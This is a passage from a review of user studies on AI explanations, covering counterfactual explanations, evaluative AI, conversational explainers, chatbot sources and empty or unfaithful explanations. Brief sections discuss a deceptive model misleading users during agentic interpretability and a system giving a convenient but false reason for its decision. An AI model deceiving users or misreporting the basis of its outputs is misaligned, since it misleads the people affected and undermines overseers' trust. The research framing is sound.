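Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy by less than five percentage points compared with no explanation, and were not significantly better than causal ones. But people were far more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more. A designer who relied on these ratings would overestimate the advantage of counterfactual explanations, since people learned about equally well from both types.

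Other studies found a wider gap between how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do. Warren and colleagues describe how Jasper van der Waa's group tested an app that recommends insulin doses. People who received contrastive rules thought they understood the app better than people without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions without reliably making them more confident. Ratings can therefore underestimate people's understanding as well as overestimate it.

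Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, repeated the comparison in four experiments, each with 173 to 186 participants. They had people rate every explanation as they read it, in case ratings at the end were too crude. They also added a second app, ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. It used the same numbers as SafeLimit under unfamiliar labels, so that participants could not draw on what they already knew about drinking.

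In the first experiment, people again found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's answers no better with them. Familiarity with the topic affected their predictions more than the type of explanation did. Participants correctly predicted 66 per cent of the answers about alcohol and 56 per cent of those about chemicals, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

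The second experiment changed only the question. Participants imagined that each new case described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactual explanations made better decisions overall, but the advantage came entirely from cases with a good outcome, such as being under the limit. When the outcome was bad, causal explanations led to better decisions. Celar and Byrne interpret this to mean that an explanation helps most when it mentions the danger. For a driver under the limit, the counterfactual explanation mentions it ("You would have been over the limit on an empty stomach"). For a driver over it, the causal explanation does ("You are over the limit because you drank on an empty stomach"). If they are right, the best form of explanation depends on the outcome. However, they noticed the pattern in a follow-up analysis, so it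 needs a separate test.

In the last two experiments, the apps and their explanations were always wrong. Counterfactuals lost their advantage in how helpful people found them and how accurately people predicted or decided. Participants agreed with the faulty alcohol app in only 42 or 43 per cent of cases, because they relied on what they knew. They agreed with ChemSafe, the faulty chemicals app, in 52 or 53 per cent of cases, roughly what guessing would produce. Someone applying for a first loan is more like the ChemSafe users, since she knows too little about credit scoring to spot a wrong explanation.

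### Which features people learn

Warren and colleagues also compared types of features. As participants moved from the first 40 cases to the second, they got better at cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, which have two possible values. They did not improve on cases that depended on weight, units or drinking time. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's finding that none of their students imagined Mr Jones arriving a few seconds earlier. People find it easier to think about a few distinct states than about points along a scale. The number of values may matter more than the type of feature, because accuracy was lowest for drinking time, which had 60 values in the experiment, and for weight, which had 36.

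They suggest that an applicant might understand "change your credit score from bad to good" better than "from 3.4 to 4.6". The experiment does not quite support this, because participants improved on two-valued features whichever explanation they read, and even when they read none. "Bad to good" would also leave the applicant unsure how much she has to raise her score. Giving both the category and the number would avoid that problem, though it would take a few more words.

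A range is another way to simplify a number. An interval counterfactual gives the lowest and highest values that lead to approval. This would have helped Günther's applicant, who assumed that any balance above $14,000 would be enough. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested such ranges with 236 people who estimated house prices. One group saw only an AI's estimate, while the others also saw feature scores, a single counterfactual or a range.

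Only the people given ranges estimated prices significantly better than those without an explanation. They were also the only ones to let the AI decide more often in a later round. That probably helped them, since people tended to make larger errors when they decided themselves. The effect disappeared when three of the house's ten features were hidden.

The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, and the advantage of single counterfactuals over no explanation was close to significant (p = .08), so Röber and colleagues go too far when they write that the results establish the superiority of ranges. When participants had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses, no group did better than any other. The ranges therefore helped participants use an estimate they were shown, but there is no evidence that participants learned how the AI worked. A range might still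 be worth giving to a loan applicant because it corrects a specific mistake about what will get her the loan, though nobody in this experiment had to act on a range.

### Leaving causes out

Miller's finding that people select a few causes when explaining an event suggests that AI systems should give shorter explanations. Winikoff's results also support this, but he did not compare contrastive explanations with equally short ones that had no foil, so the higher trust in contrastive explanations may have come from brevity alone.

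In their music recommender study (2013), Kulesza and colleagues separated two ways of simplifying an explanation. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. A bank's explanation loses completeness if it mentions two features out of thirty, and soundness if it describes a simple formula in place of the real model. (Other authors use the words differently. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, define completeness as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour, which is closer to Kulesza's soundness.)

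Kulesza's participants used explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. Completeness improved their understanding of the recommender more than soundness did, and they found the more complete explanations more worth the effort of reading. Very unsound explanations took a lot of effort to use and lost people's trust. The study was small, but it gives a reason not to shorten AI explanations simply because people shorten theirs.

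The conflict with Winikoff's results may come from users' different goals. Kulesza wanted people to understand the recommender well enough to correct it, which requires knowing about parts that did not affect the latest song. Winikoff's participants read about one action at a time and had nothing to correct. A system could serve both purposes by giving a short explanation first and letting users open the rest.

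*Selective Explanations* (Vivian Lai and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to shorten explanations using people's judgments of relevance. Users, or a panel of similar people, indicated which of a model's reasons they considered relevant in a small sample of cases, and the system used this input to select the reasons it showed for other cases. The results were promising for reducing overreliance on the AI and improving both decisions and perceptions of the AI. Some of the benefit seemed to come from users' chance to give their own input, not from the shorter explanations.

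Selecting reasons by relevance can hide a classifier's bad reasons, a risk these tests were not designed to detect. If the arthropod classifier relied on webs in the background, an entomologist would call the webs irrelevant, so the system would hide them and show her only the sensible reasons. It is safer to leave out a cause because it had little effect on the output, or because the user already knows it, than because it looks wrong.

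The form of an explanation can matter as well as its length. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers made tutoring decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions increased overreliance, while highlighting passages had no notable effect. The written reasoning may have had this effect because it gave people arguments for the AI's answer instead of only showing them where to look.

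### Evidence in place of a recommendation

All these explanations accompany an answer that the AI has already given. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed leaving out the answer, because when a system recommends something and then justifies it, users tend either to accept the recommendation without much thought or to reject it. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the system rules out unlikely options, the user chooses which of the others to examine, and the system provides evidence for and against each one.

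*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) illustrates this with a skin lesion. A conventional system would output "melanoma" and explain why. An evaluative one would list several plausible conditions, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, with the findings that support and contradict each. The explanation is still contrastive, since the doctor can compare any two conditions, and the system doesn't have to guess the foil because she chooses it.

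Miller helped to run the first controlled test. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how strongly each feature of a house supported each price:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | the other prices)]

If 60 per cent of high-priced houses had a fireplace but only 20 per cent of the others did, a fireplace would have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price, and a weight of zero means the feature makes no difference.

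One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence but not the recommendation. The third saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. Each person judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about half of them. In the table, underreliance means choosing a different answer when the AI was right. The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence, and lower scores are better.

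| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence for every price made the best decisions and took no longer to make them. Overreliance was just as low in the group that saw only the evidence for the hidden recommendation, so the reduction probably came from hiding the recommendation. Showing evidence for the other prices made people much less likely to miss a correct answer.

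The overall result depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that it had been right nine times out of ten and that people had behaved in the same way. The percentage of cases in which they wrongly followed or wrongly departed from the AI would then be

recommendation: 0.9 × 17.8 + 0.1 × 73.9 = 23.4

evidence for every price: 0.9 × 24.4 + 0.1 × 53.3 = 27.3

By this calculation, the recommendation leads to fewer such errors when the AI is right more than about three-quarters of the time. That threshold is rough, because people might rely on a more accurate system differently. Still, evaluative AI looks most useful where the AI is often wrong, or where following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring correct advice.

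Evidence can mislead people too. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price used it more than the other groups did, and often noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price when the correct answer was high, and they all chose medium.

A larger test of evaluative AI found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany, split into five groups, to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, and paid them more for better estimates. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, 0.200 for those without help and 0.230 for those with evaluative AI, who could open evidence for and against. Always answering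 "50 per cent" would score 0.25. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI makes decisions worse.

Le's participants saw the evidence immediately, while Kornowicz's had to click on it, and only 63 per cent opened both sides for all four strangers. Kornowicz's task also had just two answers, so evidence against a high income was evidence for a low one, and there were no neglected alternatives to point out. His AI was not much better than the participants, which limited how much any form of help could improve their estimates. Miller intended his approach for important decisions by people who know the subject, which neither experiment tested. A fairer test would give loan officers time to examine difficult applications.

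Evidence can also mean documents that users can read themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a language model's verdicts on factual claims, how certain the model was, and two source documents they could open. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether or not the model was right and whichever explanation they saw. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents.

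That result is about what people found useful, which may not be what improved their decisions. In a trial run, some people read the documents so thoroughly that they ignored the AI. The researchers then set a five-minute limit per claim and, instead of asking whether the claim was true, asked whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. A credit model has no such documents, but a bank could show an applicant the records of the two defaults it counted so she could check whether they were hers.

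## User tests of agents and chatbots that explain themselves

A credit model gives one output per applicant, but a robot making pancakes performs many actions in a row. If a user asks why the robot cracked an egg, it could give its goal (to make batter), the condition that made the action possible (it had an egg), or the next step (it can now beat the egg).

### Goals, conditions and next steps

In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared these three answers. Their pancake-making agent was a belief-desire-intention program with a tree of goals, like Winikoff's. Thirty people each saw one kind of explanation for 11 actions and rated how useful and natural it was.

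The goal just above the action in the tree did slightly better on average than the other two answers, but the best answer depended on the action. For three of the 11, the next step worked better. Participants also built their own explanations from parts of the tree, and these suggested that every action needed at least one element besides the goal. Broekens and colleagues drew some tentative guidelines from this:

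- Give the goal by default, and make sure that the goals in the program mean something to users.
- For a step in a fixed sequence, add the condition that made the step possible.
- For an action that starts a new phase, add the condition that made the phase's goal possible.
- For a choice between alternatives, give more of the tree, or a subgoal that users will recognise.

Only ten people rated each kind of explanation, so these findings are hypotheses. They fit Malle's account of reason explanations, in which people act on both what they want and what they believe. They don't necessarily conflict with Winikoff's algorithm, which leaves out any goal that the action shares with the foil. Broekens's participants had no foil, and without one the algorithm often includes the goal.

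Kopecka, Such and Luck later compared explanations that cite a household robot's beliefs, its goals, or both. They wanted to know which user characteristics matter, such as how rational and autonomous a user thinks the robot is. Like Broekens and colleagues, they relied on ratings of usefulness.

### Explaining what a car did

The experiment in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* used explanations written by people. Each of 54 participants watched seven of 14 short overhead animations of traffic and answered four prompts about a blue car in each scene: describe the car's actions, explain why it took those actions to reach its goal, explain how the scene influenced it, and describe changes that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the answers to the last three prompts.

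In one scene, the car turns right and stops for two pedestrians. The table paraphrases some of the answers, with their average ratings out of 5.

| Prompt | Highly rated answer | Poorly rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanism | The waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
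| Counterfactual | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit them (2.13) |

Across all scenes, answers about purpose and mechanism got slightly better ratings than counterfactual ones (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The effect on trust was even weaker. Purpose answers did no better than mechanism answers, so the prompts alone give no reason to prefer purpose answers.

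The content of the answers is stronger evidence that purpose matters. Whatever the prompt, raters thought more highly of an explanation, and trusted it more, if they thought it was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted their ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. The same people made both judgments, though, so a rater who liked an explanation may have scored it highly on everything. It is clearer evidence that even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38 per cent of the answers included phrases about purpose, such as "waited for pedestrians to cross".

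These results appear to contradict the tests with the alcohol app, in which people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. One possible reason is that the app applies a simple rule and has no goals, whereas people readily think of a car as trying to get somewhere. The wording of the counterfactual prompt may also have mattered, because it asked for a change to the scene and not for an explanation. "If nobody had been crossing, the car would not have stopped" names a cause, but a counterfactual can also convey the car's purpose, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit someone." A designer could therefore explain a car's purpose with counterfactuals that change the action instead of the circumstances.

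The study found no difference between explanations of human drivers and explanations of self-driving cars. However, only the people who wrote the explanations were told different things about who was driving. The people who rated them were asked about a self-driving car in both cases. The result therefore suggests that people write similar explanations for both kinds of driver, but it does not show whether they would judge the same explanation equally for both.

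### What people do after a robot explains itself

Ratings cannot show whether an explanation helps someone work with a robot. The literature review in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that people find robots more helpful and trustworthy when the robots take human beliefs into account. It also cites one study in which a robot's explanations did not reliably improve understanding or decisions, and another in which explanations at several levels of detail improved comprehension.

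*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) measured people's behaviour directly. A robot's objective can lack a feature its owner cares about. The robot explained which feature was missing, and people then demonstrated the movement they wanted. The researchers compared these demonstrations with unguided ones and with ones given after a rollout, an example run of the robot's behaviour. Twelve people took part. The table shows how well their demonstrations conveyed the missing feature (higher is better).

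| Task | No guidance | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.412 | 0.393 | 0.418 |
| Laptop | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.380 |

The explanation made almost no difference. As a side effect, people who concentrated on the missing feature took less care over the others. The researchers suggest pairing the feature's name with a picture of the desired behaviour, since people may know which feature matters without knowing how to demonstrate it.

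*HiBRIDGE* (2026) studies a robot that talks to a group and has to choose what kind of remark to make and whom to address. Participants rate the robot's explanations in one task, and in separate tasks they infer its behaviour and show whether they have learned its patterns. Other robot studies could copy this design, which lets researchers see whether the explanations people like are also the ones they learn from.

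### From a question to a calculation

A chatbot can explain a model reliably only if it gets its answers from the model. It therefore has to match each question to a calculation. TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system that let people question a model in conversation. Most participants preferred it, and it also improved their performance, according to He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. Their own assistant, which explains a loan model, shows how the matching can work:

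| User's question | What the program does |
|---|---|
| How does this feature affect creditworthiness in general? | Varies the feature and plots the model's predictions |
| Which features mattered most here? | Calculates SHAP scores |
| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | Searches for a counterfactual |
| What if the applicant's details were different? | Runs the model on the new details |
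| Which steps led to the prediction? | Shows a path through a decision tree |

In the simplest version, users pick a question by clicking a button. In another, they type whatever they like, and the language model GPT-4 chooses the method and puts the result into words. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explaining language models. One model rewrites the user's question, a router sends it to a specialised module, and the program returns an interactive chart with an explanation. Users don't have to write code, but they still need to understand what the chart measures.

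### A chat assistant compared with a dashboard

He and colleagues tested whether conversation improves on a dashboard that offers the same five methods in separate tabs. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got only the advice. Each of the other four groups also got either the dashboard, the chat with buttons, a version of that chat that asked about the features the user had relied on, or the GPT-4 chat.

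| Group | Correct decisions | Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Chat about the user's own features | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

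All four interfaces made people much more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard in this respect, and its users took almost three times as long as people with no explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than someone who always followed the AI. The percentages in that column are imprecise because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications, which gave each person few chances to keep a right answer.

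The chat with buttons had no significant advantage over the dashboard on any measure of understanding or trust. On the one objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the groups with other interfaces. These results do not support the claim in the paper's summary that the chat assistant led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

But that measure is questionable. It compared the three features that participants said had influenced their own decision with the features with the highest SHAP scores, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. The finding about abandoned right answers doesn't have this problem and is the better reason to be wary of the GPT-4 chat, although He and colleagues added that group later and it wasn't in their registered plan.

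They suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil found in people's understanding of objects such as zips and flush toilets. People who thought they understood the AI better tended to rely on it too much. But this explanation remains a guess, because the participants never had to explain the model, and Rozenblit and Keil exposed the illusion by asking people for explanations.

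He and colleagues based the chat about the user's own features on Miller's proposal for evaluative AI. This chat brought no significant benefit over the ordinary one, but the study did not fully test Miller's proposal because participants still saw the AI's recommendation. In Le's experiment, hiding the recommendation was probably what reduced overreliance.

### Answers that commit to nothing

Many chatbots justify their advice without running any calculation. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first it uses a score:

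1 (abnormal ECG) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear cause other than the heart)

A patient qualifies with a score of 2 or more. One patient, who is over 65, has an abnormal ECG and is waiting for a troponin result, scores 1.5. When the result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient qualifies, so it is easy to see that the troponin result changed the decision.

The clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends a specialist. A doctor asks what would happen if the troponin result alone were normal, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues argue that the doctor can't check this answer, however sensible it sounds, because it doesn't commit the chatbot to anything. They would call a system explainable only if people can change something and predict the effect.

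Their example is invented and compares a very simple formula with a chatbot that has no tools. A chatbot connected to the score could have changed the troponin result and given an exact answer, as the assistants in He's study could for the loan model. But participants in that study had access to exact answers and still followed wrong advice. Designers should therefore provide answers that users can check, and test whether users do check them.

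### Whether language models adapt to the person

If explainer and explainee build understanding together, the explainer has to notice what the other person has not understood and adjust. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether a language model can do this. Their 277 participants talked to Llama 3.1 for up to 15 minutes about sleep, black holes or the board game Quarto. The researchers instructed the model to explain the topic and, in half the conditions, also to find gaps in the user's knowledge and adapt to them.

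| | Basic instructions | Instructions to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the model engaged with them (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Thought they understood the topic (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions about applying the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions to check people's knowledge, and people wrote more and explained more themselves. They noticed the difference but did not understand the topic significantly better. In both groups, people's confidence in their understanding rose during the conversation from about 2.5 to 3.8 on the five-point scale. Fichtel and colleagues tested objective knowledge only afterwards, so their results cannot show how much of this confidence was justified.

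The model also adapted inconsistently when people were confused. In 14 conversations, a participant signalled that they had not understood. The next explanations were on average about 15 per cent easier to read for sleep and black holes, but 38 per cent harder for Quarto. These figures are rough because there were so few conversations, and simpler sentences are only one way to help a confused person. People adapted more readily in the experiment on George's assault, but the researcher had told them what the listener knew.

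Scores on the knowledge questions were slightly more spread out with the adaptive instructions. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptation helped some people, but by the same reasoning it hindered others. Participants who explained more themselves tended to score higher, which is a more useful clue. The correlation was weak (0.16), and people who already knew more may have explained more, but the result agrees with Lombrozo's robot experiment, in which people learned by explaining. Fichtel and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, in which an AI that framed its explanations as questions helped people judge arguments better than one that stated them. Both results support using Walton's test questions rather than having a chatbot do all the explaining.

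This experiment was about general knowledge, not an AI system's decisions. Explaining a bank's credit model is likely to be harder, because a language model's training data includes a great deal about sleep but nothing about that credit model.

### Explanations and sources in a chatbot's answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how the form of a chatbot's answer affects whether people believe it. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta. ChatGPT and Perplexity had produced the material in 2024, and half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

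The table shows how many answers people got right. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming people would behave the same way with a chatbot that was right nine times out of ten.

| Theta's answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong | If Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
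| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Theta was wrong half the time in the experiment, and sources alone were slightly better overall than sources with an explanation. If a chatbot were usually right, an explanation would help more often than it hurt, but people would still be worst at catching errors when the chatbot gave an explanation and no sources. That matters most where a single error could do serious harm. Real users might also trust an accurate chatbot more. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

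Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37 per cent right, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not click. Part of that difference may be due to the kind of person who checks sources. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's sources.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of South America as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83 per cent of the time when it did not. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers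 had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the effect is real, users would lose a warning if a chatbot became more consistent without becoming more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions.

Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65 per cent of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28 per cent if it had one. Dialogue can correct a mistake only if the user keeps asking questions, which people are less likely to do after a satisfying first answer.

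In a smaller study before the main one, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described, at least in part, how it had reached its answers. The explanations actually gave reasons to think the answers were correct, which is closer to justification. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, recommend that AI systems deliberately offer this kind of justification. A nurse who sees that kidney function added 0.15 to a medication recommendation still has to work out why the change makes medical sense, and a language model could explain that to her. They base the recommendation on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They accept that such explanations must be medically valid and that they raise difficult questions of responsibility.

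The nurse could use her own training to assess medical reasons, which she can't do with a SHAP score. But a language model can produce plausible medical reasons for a bad recommendation, and Kim's results suggest that many people would accept them. The display should at least separate the medical reasons for the dose from what the model based it on, and link those reasons to sources the nurse can open.

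### Models that teach people about themselves

A more ambitious proposal is that a language model should teach users about itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) define agentic interpretability as a conversation over many turns in which the model actively helps the user understand it. The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user gradually forms a picture of how the model works. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the inside of a model without its cooperation.

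Their main reason is that models may learn things that people don't know. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Been Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could talk. It would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, introduce a new word for a concept that humans lack, and set puzzles at the right level. They also suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internal workings, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during surgery.

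The proposal depends on the model's cooperation, and its proponents acknowledge that a deceptive model could mislead the user. For tasks such as checking models for hidden goals, they recommend inspective methods. They think a long conversation would make deception harder because the model would have to avoid contradicting itself, and harder still if researchers could compare its answers with what they saw inside it. Kim's experiment with Theta gives some evidence that people notice contradictions, but the contradictions in that experiment were accidental, and a capable model trying to deceive might leave fewer.

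Such conversations are hard to evaluate because every user asks different questions and the model responds differently each time. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) says this makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate. It adds that a model may hallucinate when describing its own limitations. Been Kim and colleagues suggest using language models instead of people in some tests. But simulated users would probably lack some of the variety that makes these conversations hard to evaluate, since the models in Besch and Gerstenberg's test varied less than people did.

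Another suggestion is to measure whether people do better at a practical task, such as finding a fault in a model. Some of the model's explanations in such a test should be wrong, so that researchers can see whether users notice. The experiments with He's assistants and with Theta included wrong answers, and without those answers the more persuasive versions would have looked like a clear improvement.

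Been Kim and colleagues also propose that the model write a summary at the end of each conversation for other people to examine and criticise. This would give them a fixed text to discuss, but the model would be summarising its own account of itself, so they would have to check the model separately to find out whether that account is true.

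## Comparing explanations with what the system did

An explanation can suit the person who asked for it and still be false. Miller accepts some of that risk. For systems meant to win trust, he would put simplicity, generality and coherence "beside or even above likelihood". He extends the idea to behaviour, suggesting that a program might choose an action less likely to achieve its goal if an observer would find that action easier to understand. Elsewhere in the review he calls truth a necessary condition for a good explanation, though his definition also covers facts that merely seem likely.

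His advice makes some sense when nobody can find out the cause. A mechanic who can't tell which of two faults stopped a car has to mention one of them first, and the simpler one is easier to follow. But when a system explains its own output, its engineers can look for the cause by changing an input, running the system again and seeing whether the output changes.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because its model counted her recent house move against her, but tells her the reason was her income because she will accept that more easily. She may spend two years earning more and then be refused again. The bank is also worse off, because if its explanations are convincing whatever the model did, people will trust a faulty model as much as a sound one, and applicants who could have pointed out a fault won't know there is one.

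### Empty reasons

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether a reason needs any content to be effective. At a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people just before they put money in the copying machine, mentioned having 5 or 20 pages, and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason. Others heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using the machine, and the rest heard "because I'm in a rush". Langer and colleagues called the uninformative reason "placebic". They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine. The table shows how many people agreed.

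| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, until the favour is large enough to make them listen.

The evidence from this famous study is thin. Among people asked for a small favour, 9 out of 15 agreed when given no reason and 14 out of 15 agreed when given an empty one. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, puts the standard error of that difference at 14 percentage points. When he combines small and large favours, 37.5 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 50 per cent when given an empty one and 62.5 per cent when given a real one, so the real reason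 did help. The experimenter also knew the hypothesis in half of the sessions.

Gelman also describes a partial replication that Folkes published in 1985. It used different wording and did not reproduce the result. People were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt sick, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one most people cite the study for.

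Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeated the idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten read how the app calculated calories and how certain it was.

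Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Both of those groups also rated their trust in the app higher on nearly every question. With ten people in each group, the difference could be chance. The empty explanations also had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal, the salad, would give the best result, but the reason given, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", was not a good one.

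A larger experiment compared people's ratings with what they had learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people in the United States worked out when someone should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension, to get the most money over a lifetime. Participants practised on ten invented cases and saw the best answer after each. One group got nothing else. A second group also read an empty explanation from an AI agent, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third read a useful one, for example that this person will live long, so should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help. The table gives the average error in years.

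| Explanation | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had read empty ones. They also made smaller errors than people who had read no explanations, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = .07). They earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. Empty explanations taught people nothing, yet people were as satisfied with the agent that gave them as with the agent that gave useful ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

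Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them. Shymanski and colleagues could not determine whether the two groups' ratings differed. People who had done well on the test gave higher ratings, so they may partly have been rating their own score.

Empty or false explanations don't always persuade people. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu that Shymanski and colleagues describe, empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions. Most people have an opinion about a song, but a loan applicant has much less to check a bank's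 explanation against.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used another control that would be easy to copy, an explanation from a different case. Two language models turned SHAP scores for forecasts of a household's electricity use into short texts, and the same two models served as the readers. An explanation from the wrong case raised their confidence about as much as the right one, and neither made them more accurate. When estimating how far off a forecast was, they were right 42 per cent of the time without the text and 39 per cent with it. The experiment needs repeating with people to show whether the results hold for human readers.

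### Arguments for wrong answers

A chatbot's explanation is usually detailed, but it can support a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about a problem but could seldom solve it themselves. Each saw eight of the AI's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right.

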